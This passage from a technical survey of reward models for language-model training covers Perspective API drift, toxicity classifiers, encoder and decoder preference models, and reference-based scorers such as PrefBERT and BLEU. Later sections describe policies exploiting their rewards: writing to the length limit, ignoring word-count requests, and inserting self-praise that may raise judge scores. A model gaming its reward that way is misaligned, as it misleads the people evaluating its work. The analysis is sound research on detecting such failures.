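Jigsaw could change the Perspective API model at any time, and users couldn't stay on an old version. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about two and a half years after its release. The number of toxic prompts fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. The toxicity score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for an opening sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for some vulgar sentences rose.

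Many of these changes were corrections. Prompts containing "black" or "white" were prominent among those that lost the toxic label, so the update probably removed some of the bias. Rescoring also changed published results on HELM, a public benchmark of 37 language models that was then less than six months old. The toxicity figures of 13 models changed, and one of OpenAI's models moved from 35th place to 23rd.

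Updating the classifier during training can change the reward for the same sentence, and preference pairs labelled before and after the update may contradict each other. Quark would be particularly affected, because it keeps old continuations in its pool and sorts them together with new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model. A developer who uses an outside service as a reward can do the same at every checkpoint, and stop the run if the scores change.

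In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) accounted for changes in Perspective by rerunning the main competing methods' evaluations with its current version. They then repeated the comparison with a toxicity classifier whose weights anyone can download. Both classifiers gave the same relative results.

Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This hardly matters for the 20-token continuations in most detoxification experiments, but if a policy wrote several paragraphs, the reward would not penalize abuse after roughly the first hundred words.

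### After Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access from new users in February 2026. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat an experiment that used Perspective as its reward.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but to score a policy's new outputs, a developer needs one of the several replacements for Perspective.

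| | Can a developer keep one version? | What decides the meaning of "toxic" | Main drawback as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by saving the weights | Labels from three Jigsaw competitions | Treats profanity as toxic whatever the intent, and covers seven languages |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes, if the prompt also stays the same | A policy written in the prompt | Results depend on how the developer words the policy |
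| OpenAI's moderation service | Not through its "latest" label, because the model behind it can change | Thirteen fixed categories | The developer again depends on a company's service |

Detoxify, a family of small classifiers, is the closest to a direct substitute. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But Detoxify's training data came from Jigsaw, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. The RoBERTa classifier that Hugging Face used for detoxification is also available to download.

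Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no current classifier both guarantees repeatable results and comes with a precise definition of what it measures. Until one does, they recommend models with open weights and clear version numbers. Saved weights keep the reward function the same throughout a run, but they also preserve every false alarm and miss slurs invented later. A developer can update the classifier between runs, after comparing the old and new versions on the same harmless sentences about each group.

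## Encoder reward models for general human preferences

Sentiment, norm-breaking and toxicity are single traits of a text. Someone choosing between two answers from a chat assistant weighs many traits, such as whether each answer is correct and addresses the question, and whether the assistant should have answered at all. A reward model for general preferences has to predict the overall choice.

Most reward models for general human preferences are decoders with billions of parameters, but a few developers have tried encoders with 150 to 435 million. These encoders can do well on one kind of comparison when they have trained on many similar pairs, but across many kinds of comparison they do much worse than decoders that are only slightly larger.

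### OpenAssistant's DeBERTa

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat assistant, released the widely used reward model *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* in February 2023. It is built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT with about 435 million parameters. OpenAssistant lists four training datasets for the model. In three of them, people compared two texts: summaries, answers from a web-searching model called WebGPT, or replies from Anthropic's assistants. The Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, has about 169,000 pairs and covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth dataset is synthetic.

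The model reads a question and one answer as a single sequence and returns one number. OpenAssistant doesn't name the loss, but it was almost certainly the usual pairwise loss, since the model was trained on pairs of answers and scores each answer separately.

On held-out pairs, OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2* picked the preferred text in 61.6% of the WebGPT comparisons, 71.5% of the summary comparisons and 69.3% of the Anthropic ones, according to its model card. It scored 99.9% on the synthetic pairs, probably because some surface pattern reveals the preferred text, as OpenAssistant suspects.

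People often disagree about which of two texts is better, and no model can predict a label that depends on who gave it. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for the summary and Anthropic data at 60% to 70%. So although the first three figures look poor when guessing would score 50%, the DeBERTa model was about as accurate on those two datasets as the labels allow.

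RewardBench largely avoids this problem by using pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check, such as working code against code with a bug. The reward model scores each answer separately and is correct on a pair if the better answer gets the higher score. The 2,985 pairs cover easy and hard chat questions, safety (mostly whether to refuse) and reasoning.

*Tiny Reward Models* combines the two chat groups and reports that OpenAssistant's model scores 82.8% on chat, 73.4% on safety and 38.5% on reasoning. The reasoning score is worse than guessing, so on pairs like these the model would give the wrong answer the higher reward more often than not.

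The chat score also hides a weak result on one of the five groups of easy chat questions. In the detailed results from Lambert and colleagues, the model gets 41.1% on AlpacaEval Length and between 97% and 100% on the other four groups. The name suggests the group tests for bias towards answers of a certain length, and a model that judged answers partly by their length could produce this pattern.

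### Tiny Reward Models

Sarah Pan's *Tiny Reward Models* (July 2025) is the most thorough attempt to update encoder reward models. Pan started from the two sizes of ModernBERT, with about 150 and 400 million parameters, and trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety.

Instead of adding a scoring head, Pan turned the comparison into a fill-in-the-blank question. The input begins with an instruction such as "Which response is safer?" Both responses follow, under the labels Choice 0 and Choice 1, and the text ends with "The better option is choice" and a masked word. If d is the digit of the preferred response, the loss is

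loss = −log P( masked word = d | instruction, both responses )

ModernBERT was pretrained to predict masked words. This format uses the same task, which may be why it worked better than a new head. Pan also tried labelling every token of a response as good or bad, which also did worse than this format.

Training can damage what an encoder already knows about language, and Pan used two methods that limit how much it changes. One was to freeze the lower layers. The other was DoRA, a variant of a common method called LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. DoRA treats the length and direction of each column of W separately and applies the correction only to the direction:

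W′ = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of each column, and m holds the new lengths, which training adjusts directly. Pan's B and A had a rank of 128. If W is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, a quarter as many as W.

All the training pairs were already public, so Pan needed no new labels. The chat specialists had about 183,000 pairs, most of them from HH-RLHF. The reasoning specialists had 55,000 and the safety specialists 42,000. Pan trained each model for one pass over its data. Pan also trained a single 400-million-parameter model on all the pairs.

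| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, 435M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| One model for all domains, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

The larger reasoning specialist and a decoder 175 times its size scored 0.6 points apart, which is within sampling error. The safety specialist came within 4 points of the same decoder, but the chat specialist was 11 points behind. The larger specialists averaged 86.4% over the three domains, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model used as a judge.

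The chat column probably reflects easy questions more than hard ones. Pan calls the column a weighted average of the two groups but doesn't give the weights. Lambert and colleagues list OpenAssistant's model at 83.2% on the easy questions. If every question counted equally, the model would have needed about 82% on the hard questions to average 82.8%, but the best of the 20 leading open models in their table scored only 76.8% on those.

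### How far to trust the specialists' scores

The specialists had an advantage over most of the models in the comparison because they received both answers at once, whereas standard RewardBench scoring gives the reward model one answer at a time. Part of the specialists' accuracy may therefore come from the format rather than from the encoder. Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like and argues that a developer could set up a real application the same way, which is true of some applications.

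The reasoning questions may also be easier than they look. Half of the reasoning score comes from mathematics, where the correct answer is always a human-written reference and the wrong one is written by a language model. A classifier could learn to tell human answers from machine answers without checking the mathematics. OpenAssistant's score of 38.5% makes this more plausible, because a model with no ability in mathematics or code should score 50%. Some feature that affects OpenAssistant's scores, perhaps style or length, must differ systematically between right and wrong answers. A specialist trained on similar pairs could learn to use the same feature to prefer the right answers.

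Pan's training pairs were probably similar. Pan trained the reasoning specialist only on the Skywork collection, which, according to *RewardBench 2*, its makers curated to produce reward models that score highly on existing benchmarks. The version Pan used excludes overlapping questions, but that doesn't remove any shared style. Pan also tried several settings for each specialist and doesn't describe a separate set of pairs for choosing the best one. If Pan chose by RewardBench score, the reported scores are somewhat inflated.

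It isn't clear which part of the method mattered. Pan reports that DoRA helped a great deal on reasoning but leaves separate tests of each technique to future work. The best settings follow no obvious pattern. The larger chat specialist did best with 26 layers frozen, leaving only two to train, while the smaller one did best with two layers frozen. A developer copying the method will probably have to search for the best settings again.

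Needing three models is a practical limitation because real users' questions, unlike the benchmark's, aren't sorted by domain. If a user asks for code that could do harm, the developer has to decide whether the reasoning or the safety specialist should judge the reply. The single model avoids that choice but averages 75.6%, below even the three small specialists at 78.4%. Pan also tried averaging the specialists' weights but couldn't get a model that did well in every domain.

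Pan didn't train a policy with any of these models. The results measure how often the encoders pick the better of two existing answers, and high accuracy on such a test doesn't guarantee a good reward.

### Turning comparisons into a training signal

A model that compares two answers doesn't score them separately, but it can still be used in all three ways as a reward model.

Preference pairs for DPO are the simplest case, because DPO only requires a label for which answer is better. The encoder should compare each pair twice, once in each order, since it may favour whichever answer comes first. If the two results conflict, the developer can drop the pair.

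Best-of-n requires a way to pick the best of many candidates. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built an encoder called PairRanker to choose among the answers of 11 language models. It reads the question and two answers together and scores each answer. The difference between the scores is its confidence that the first answer is better. Jiang and colleagues argue that good answers often differ only slightly, and that even people struggle to judge one without seeing the other.

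With n candidates, PairRanker can run all n(n − 1) ordered comparisons and score each candidate by the sum of its leads over the others. For 16 candidates, that takes 240 comparisons. Another method needs fewer comparisons because it keeps the best answer so far and compares it with each remaining candidate once. Running each of these comparisons in both orders takes 30 comparisons for 16 candidates. The full set of comparisons gave better results, so Jiang and colleagues made it the default.

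Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, and GRPO offers a natural way to get one because it already samples several responses to each prompt. Let p(i, j) be the encoder's probability that response i beats response j, averaged over both orders. The reward for response i is its average chance of winning against the others in its group of G responses:

r_i = [ sum of p(i, j) over every other response j ] / (G − 1)

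Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.4. Then A's reward is 0.75, B's is 0.30 and C's is 0.45, so training makes A more likely and the other two less likely.

The average reward in this example is always 0.5, because each win for one response is a loss for another. This doesn't affect GRPO, which compares each response with the group average anyway. But the developer can't use the reward curve to detect failed training. With an ordinary reward model, a flat curve suggests that training has failed, whereas here the curve stays flat even if every response is improving.

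This method also takes more computation. A group of 8 responses needs 56 comparisons, each on a text containing two responses, while an ordinary reward model scores 8 texts. Comparing each response with only a few others would reduce the number of comparisons.

Alternatively, the encoder can compare every new response with one stored answer from the starting model. This takes two comparisons per response, and the average reward rises as the policy improves. But once the policy wins nearly every time, the reward levels off near 1 and no longer distinguishes good responses from very good ones.

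### Best-of-64 with RoBERTa in 2023

Some evidence suggests that people prefer answers chosen by a small encoder. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) trained RoBERTa-large reward models and used them to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels by comparing about 46,500 pairs of answers for $600 and separately rating 24,600 single answers from 1 to 7 for $150.

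A system's win rate is how often people preferred its answers to those of a reference model. When people compared answers directly, using the reward model trained on comparisons to choose answers raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and using the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3 points. When people rated each answer separately, the gains were 4 and 5 points. So the encoder improved the answers, but the size of the gain depended on how people judged them.

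Bansal and colleagues found a likely reason. When people or GPT-3.5 rated two answers separately, the preference implied by the ratings differed from their direct comparison almost 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate outcome. A developer who wants users to prefer the new answers in a side-by-side test should therefore collect comparisons, even though they cost more.

GPT-3.5's labels were about as reliable as another person's. They matched the majority of three human annotators 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person's. But Alpaca was a weak model by current standards, and a small encoder may be less useful for improving a policy whose answers are already mostly good.

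### Encoders and decoders on the same preferences

Small encoders can sometimes compete with decoders. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, compared ten encoders and decoders on Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, adapting each with LoRA. They then gave every model four extra facts about each response: its length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and how close its meaning was to the prompt's. The reward became the sum of three parts, based on the encoder's summary of the text, the four facts, and the two in combination.

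| Accuracy on HH-RLHF pairs (%) | Type | Text only | With four extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, 435M | Encoder | 72 | 83 |
| Starling-RM, 7B | Decoder | 70 | 79 |
| OpenAssistant's Pythia reward model, 6.9B | Decoder | 69 | 78 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, 184M | Encoder | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-2 Large helpfulness reward model, 774M | Decoder | 64 | 71 |

OpenAssistant's encoder came first both times, ahead of decoders about 16 times its size. However, its original training data already included HH-RLHF, which gave it an advantage. DeBERTa-v3-base, which had never been a reward model, finished behind both large decoders. The decoders also predate the stronger generation of 2025. The result shows that a small encoder can match a much larger decoder on a dataset it has already trained on, but not that encoders are better at judging preferences.

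The jump from 72% to 83% is harder to explain. It takes the model far above the 60% to 70% ceiling that Lambert and colleagues gave for this kind of data. The facts are also simple, and most of them were already available to the encoder in the text. Length alone added 3 points, although preferred responses averaged only 16 characters longer than rejected ones, and both averaged about 950 characters. Someone should replicate the result before a developer relies on it.

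Even if the gain is real, adding features such as length and toxicity could make the reward easier to exploit. If length adds to the score, a policy can raise it by writing longer responses. The toxicity score came from Detoxify, so the policy would learn to avoid harmless identity terms that Detoxify wrongly flags. An encoder can learn both biases from text alone, but separate terms in the formula let the policy benefit from them directly.

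### Small decoders

The strongest competition for encoders now comes from small decoders. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest is only 1.5 times the size of Pan's larger encoders, and it scores each answer separately.

| | Original RewardBench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 |
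| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 |

The 0.6B model scores 85.2%, close to the 86.4% average of Pan's three specialist models, but it covers every domain on its own and can score an answer without comparing it with another. It averages 70.9% over seven benchmarks, just below the 71.6% of a 70-billion-parameter reward model from 2024.

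Liu and colleagues attribute the Skywork models' performance to their training data, 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million public ones. People checked a small part of these using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human decisions as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. The Skywork models trained on more than 90 times as many pairs as Pan's encoders, which had about 279,000 in total.

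Liu and colleagues also warn against relying on the original RewardBench. As models improved from about 80% to over 90% on it, their scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently rise. An encoder that scores 86% there could therefore be much weaker elsewhere than another model with the same score.

### Encoders on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a harder test. Most of its questions come from real users' conversations that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

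EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, from a small project for evaluating language models, gives results for OpenAssistant's encoder, with scores from the official leaderboard, and for EvalForge's own, a DeBERTa with 184 million parameters and the usual scoring head. EvalForge trained its model on 60,700 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model chose the better answers. The last column, from RewardBench 2, shows a small decoder for comparison.

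| RewardBench 2 accuracy (%) | OpenAssistant's encoder, 435M | EvalForge's encoder, 184M | Skywork-Reward-V2 decoder, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 38.5 | 28.8 | 76.2 |
| Following precise instructions | 26.9 | 23.1 | 45.6 |
| Mathematics | 50.3 | 47.1 | 69.4 |
| Safety | 36.7 | 35.8 | 93.1 |
| Staying on topic | 27.7 | 15.8 | 96.0 |
| Ties | 12.0 | 1.4 | 67.7 |
| Average | 32.0 | 25.3 | 74.7 |

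Both encoders score close to chance in several domains. The gap is widest in the test of staying on topic, where the three bad answers respond to slightly different questions. EvalForge's encoder does worse than chance there, so something in the off-topic answers must raise their scores. The project's explanation for the encoder's errors in general is that training on UltraFeedback made it favour long, elaborate answers.

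Both do best on mathematics. OpenAssistant's model picks the right answer about half the time, twice the rate of guessing, although it did worse than guessing on the original benchmark's reasoning questions. In RewardBench 2, language models wrote both the right and wrong answers, so a preference for machine-written mathematics no longer lowers the model's score. Its better result supports the suspicion that style affected the original reasoning scores, including the 91.2% for Pan's specialist.

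EvalForge's results also show how much an encoder's accuracy depends on seeing data like its training data. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, EvalForge's model was right 70.3% of the time, while OpenAssistant's larger model was right 60.1% of the time. OpenAssistant's model did better on RewardBench 2. EvalForge's model also agreed with one human rater on 6 of 15 choices, but 15 choices are too few to distinguish that result from chance.

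Encoders can do better than these two models. One dates from early 2023, and the other is a small project with modest data. *Tiny Reward Models* gives no RewardBench 2 scores for its ModernBERT specialists, but it reports that also training the chat specialist on ordinary conversations raised its accuracy on a chat test from 78.8% to 83.9%. A lack of such training is therefore one likely handicap.

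Experiments in *RewardBench 2* suggest the same. Two reward models were trained on the same 350,000 or so pairs. The one built on Llama 8B before its chat training averaged 64.9%, and the one built on it after chat training averaged 72.8%. Most current decoders come with chat training, while encoders such as ModernBERT don't. Even the first model, which had neither chat training nor 26 million pairs, did far better than these encoders, though at 8 billion parameters it is about 20 times as large as Pan's bigger ones.

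A fair comparison would train ModernBERT-large and a decoder of similar size on the same conversations and preference pairs. The encoder might do well, since encoders beat larger decoders at classifying text in Weller and colleagues' paired models. For now, a developer who wants a small, ready-made judge of general quality should start with a decoder such as the 0.6B Skywork model. An encoder is more reasonable when the developer needs only one kind of comparison and has plenty of similar training pairs, or when the encoder can check each answer against a reference, as in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025).

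## Encoders that score an answer against a reference answer

An encoder that scores an answer without a reference answer, such as a reply about what causes the tides, has to rely on facts it picked up in training to judge whether the answer is correct. A reference answer, a text that someone already considers good, makes the job easier because the encoder only has to compare two texts. This task is similar to judging whether one sentence follows from another, where Weller and colleagues' encoder beat a decoder more than twice its size.

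This kind of scorer needs a reference answer for every training prompt. Many public datasets include them, and a large language model can write more. Users' questions come without references, so the scorer can't choose the best of n answers for a user, but it can supply rewards during reinforcement learning or label preference pairs for DPO.

Most questions also have many good answers, and the reference is only one of them. A scorer that measures only similarity to the reference will mark down a good answer that takes a different approach.

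Two experiments from 2025 used a small scorer of this kind as a reward in GRPO and compared it with ready-made measures. In the one on general questions, an encoder trained to score answers improved the policy, while an LLM judge rated policies trained on two ready-made measures below the untrained model. In the one on exam explanations, an unmodified model that measures similarity of meaning gave the best results.

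### Ready-made measures of similarity

ROUGE-L counts shared words. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, a common version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "the heart has four chambers". The correct answer "the human heart contains four chambers" shares four words with it and scores 8/11, or 0.73. The wrong answer "the heart has two chambers" also shares four words, but scores 8/10, or 0.80, because it is shorter.

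BERTScore compares an answer with a reference answer using an encoder such as BERT, without further training. It matches each token's vector with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities, so synonyms get credit. An answer with "two chambers" may still score high against a reference with "four chambers", because "two" and "four" are similar words in identical contexts.

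Embedding similarity compares whole texts. A model turns each text into one vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Like BERTScore, this method needs no labels from the developer.

### How PrefBERT works

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduces PrefBERT, a ModernBERT with 150 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 examples from two public datasets, MOCHA and Prometheus-preference, so they needed no new labelling. Each example has a reference answer, a generated answer and a rating of the generated answer's quality from 1 to 5. The model's Hugging Face page lists a third dataset, Pedants, so the released weights may differ from the model in the paper.

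The encoder reads the reference, a separator and the generated answer as one sequence. If h is its summary vector for the sequence, the reward is

score = σ( w · h + b )

where training sets the weights w and the number b. The sigmoid keeps the score between 0 and 1, so the researchers put the ratings on the same scale. A rating of s becomes r = (s − 1)/4, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = average of (score − r)²

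An answer rated 4 has a target of 0.75. A score of 0.55 adds 0.04 to the loss and a score of 0.15 adds 0.36, so an error three times as large adds nine times as much. Unlike the pairwise loss, this loss gives the score a fixed meaning. Ratings also distinguish good answers from acceptable ones, which two-class labels can't do.

PrefBERT's input doesn't include the question. If a user asks for three sentences, PrefBERT can only detect that an answer is much longer than a reference that followed the request. References that ignore the user's instructions would therefore train the policy to ignore instructions too.

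In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the PrefBERT paper, Liang, Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One model response was 688 words long and argued that the request made no sense. The other was a 58-word appeal.

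| | 688-word response | 58-word response |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GRM-Llama-3B (a decoder reward model) | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fail to distinguish the two responses because the scores are so close. In GRPO, however, the size of the gap matters less than it seems, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards in the group:

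advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If a group contained only these two responses, every measure in the table would give one an advantage of 1 and the other −1. ROUGE-L would therefore push the policy towards the good response as hard as PrefBERT would, while BERTScore would push it equally hard towards the bad one. A reward with a narrow range can still work well if it usually ranks responses correctly.

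### PrefBERT against the ready-made measures

The policies were Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which already had chat training. The researchers trained them with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts from ELI5, Alpaca and LongForm. In ELI5, Reddit users explain things simply. Alpaca's answers come from an early OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs human-written documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. Each policy trained on one reward. For comparison, they also trained the same models directly on the reference answers, without any reward.

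GPT-4 then rated answers to about 3,300 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, with access to the reference answers. Four of the researchers rated the 3-billion-parameter policies' answers to 150 of those prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Training | GPT-4's rating, 1.5B policy | GPT-4's rating, 3B policy | Human rating, 3B policy | Words per answer, 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
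| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO with GRM-Llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Directly on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

By GPT-4's ratings, PrefBERT matched a decoder reward model 20 times its size, and the larger policy trained with it beat a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training, which averaged 3.69. Training with the ready-made measures gave worse results than no further training, slightly worse for the larger policy and much worse for the smaller one.

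Human raters scored the larger policy level with the untrained model or slightly above it after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore, so their ratings don't confirm that these rewards harmed it. They didn't rate the smaller policies' answers, so the evidence for the large drops there comes only from GPT-4.

PrefBERT's reported lead over the untrained model is also smaller in the human ratings, at 0.15 points, but it is based on a miscalculated average. The PrefBERT policy's overall rating is given as 3.36, although it averaged 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three datasets. With 50 prompts from each dataset, the overall rating should be 3.55, against 3.27 for the untrained model, which makes the lead 0.28. If individual ratings varied by about one point, the margin of error on either lead would be roughly 0.2. On the recalculated averages, the PrefBERT policy still comes first among the 3-billion-parameter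 models, and BERTScore and ROUGE-L fall just below the untrained model.

The human raters might also have recognised the PrefBERT policy's answers. All five of its sample answers in the paper begin with "Certainly!", and 81% of its answers used formatting such as headings and lists, compared with 29% for the untrained model. The raters had also built PrefBERT, so outside raters would have provided stronger evidence.

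### Length and the larger reward model

GRM-Llama-3B scores an answer without a reference, and it gave longer answers higher scores. By step 60 of training, the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. According to Liang and colleagues, the policy followed none of the requests for a set number of words, and some answers were cut off. Training the 3-billion-parameter policy also took 10 hours longer than with the other rewards, because long answers take longer to generate.

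GPT-4 rated this policy highest among the trained models, but people gave it one of the lowest ratings, so the failure would not have shown up in an experiment that used only the LLM judge.

PrefBERT's lead over BERTScore and ROUGE-L in GPT-4's ratings may partly reflect the same bias toward longer answers, since its policy wrote answers a third longer than the untrained model's. Ranking the six versions of the larger policy by answer length gives almost the same order as ranking them by GPT-4's rating. Only two policies switch places, and their answers differ by two words on average. Length can't explain all the differences in rating, because the GRM-Llama-3B policy wrote 450 more words per answer than the PrefBERT policy and was rated only 0.01 higher.

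The comparison also doesn't show that encoders resist length bias better than decoders. Only PrefBERT had a reference answer to compare against, and it and GRM-Llama-3B were trained on different data. A decoder trained on PrefBERT's 19,000 examples might have avoided the problem too.

PrefBERT has its own weaknesses. When asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the policy trained with it described a technology entrepreneur, but the reference answer describes a film actor. The researchers nevertheless present this as an example of the policy following instructions well. In another answer, the policy wrote that its reply "meticulously follows the request, ensuring clarity, organization, depth, and insight". Clarity and organisation were among the criteria in both the policy's training prompt and GPT-4's instructions, so such self-praise might have raised the policy's ratings without improving the answer.

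### Why similarity to the reference hurt

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* suggests that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, since ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 during training and BERTScore by 0.25. This explanation is less convincing because GRPO rescales rewards. A rise of 0.25 is also large for BERTScore, which gave the two very different *Exorcist* responses nearly the same score. The policy trained with BERTScore learned to raise its reward, but GPT-4 still rated its answers lower than the untrained model's.

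A more likely explanation is that many of the references were worse than what the policy could already write. A similarity score is highest for an answer identical to the reference, so when the reference is poor, the score trains a good policy to write worse answers. PrefBERT learned from ratings, which can be high for an answer that says more than the reference or says it better.

The results for individual datasets support this. On ELI5, whose references are casual Reddit comments, training with BERTScore as the reward lowered the smaller policy's rating by 1.27, from 3.61 to 2.34, compared with about 0.4 on Alpaca and LongForm. Training the larger policy directly on the references lowered its rating by 1.71 on ELI5 and 0.43 on Alpaca. When asked why the Big Bang counts as a singular event, the directly trained model began its answer with "We don't know."

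Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that ready-made measures can work well with better references. They mostly used BLEU, an older measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of one to four words and penalises answers shorter than the reference. On 889 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, BLEU with five references written by language models matched the users' choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. ROUGE-L and BERTScore matched users' choices about as often as BLEU did.

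The quality of the reference mattered a lot. With one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU matched users' preferences more than 72% of the time. With one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, it matched them 60.9% of the time, which is worse than choosing answers by length.

Chang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,000 difficult prompts and tested it on four benchmarks scored by an LLM judge.

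| Reward | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 34.3 |
| BERTScore, five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| BLEU, five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 44.1 |

BERTScore had failed in the PrefBERT experiment, but here it worked as well as a reward model 50 times the size of PrefBERT. The run with Gemini's references brought almost no gain, probably because they were too long for the policy to match. They averaged 670 tokens, and the policy could generate only 512 during training.

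Human ratings were consistent with the benchmark scores. In a separate comparison of policies trained on 5,000 prompts, two of the researchers rated the BLEU policy's answers at least as good as the reward-model policy's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures include ties, so they suggest similar quality rather than a win for BLEU. The researchers had removed opening phrases such as "Certainly!" so that raters couldn't use them to identify a model. Such phrases don't prove that a policy is exploiting its reward, since the BLEU policy opened 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" even though fewer than 1% of its references contained the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies a habit Qwen already had.

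The starting models also differed. Chang and colleagues trained a Qwen model that hadn't had chat training, and such a model can learn how to answer a question from almost any competent reference. The official chat version of the same model scores 51.2 on these benchmarks, well above every policy in the table. The PrefBERT experiment started from chat versions, which had much less to learn from the references and more existing ability that training could damage.

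Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, report similar gains from a weak starting point. With BLEU as the reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with no chat training rose from 9.6 to 23.8 on average over five benchmarks. But direct training on the references for the same prompts reached 26.7, an 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 28.8, and the researchers' own method reached 31.1. Their method rewards answers for containing key terms that a language model extracted from the reference, and for passing simple automatic checks on length and formatting. The key terms make up about 15% of a reference, so the policy can phrase the rest differently.

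### Embedding similarity for exam explanations

*Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) used a ready-made model as a reward on a much narrower task, to get a language model to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exam. The references were step-by-step explanations that tutors had written for each question.

The policy was an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Pappone and colleagues first trained it on 28 textbooks, then directly on the questions and explanations, and finally for 1,000 steps with GRPO, generating six answers per question. An unmodified embedding model supplied the similarity reward:

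R = 4 · [ cos(v_answer, v_reference) − cos(v_answer, v_average) ]

Here v_answer and v_reference are the vectors for the policy's explanation and the tutor's, and v_average is the average vector of randomly chosen texts from the dataset. The formula uses subtraction because exam explanations all resemble one another. Suppose a specific explanation has a cosine of 0.90 with the reference and 0.70 with the average, and a vague one has 0.78 and 0.76. Similarity to the reference alone would score them 0.90 and 0.78, while the formula scores them 0.80 and 0.08.

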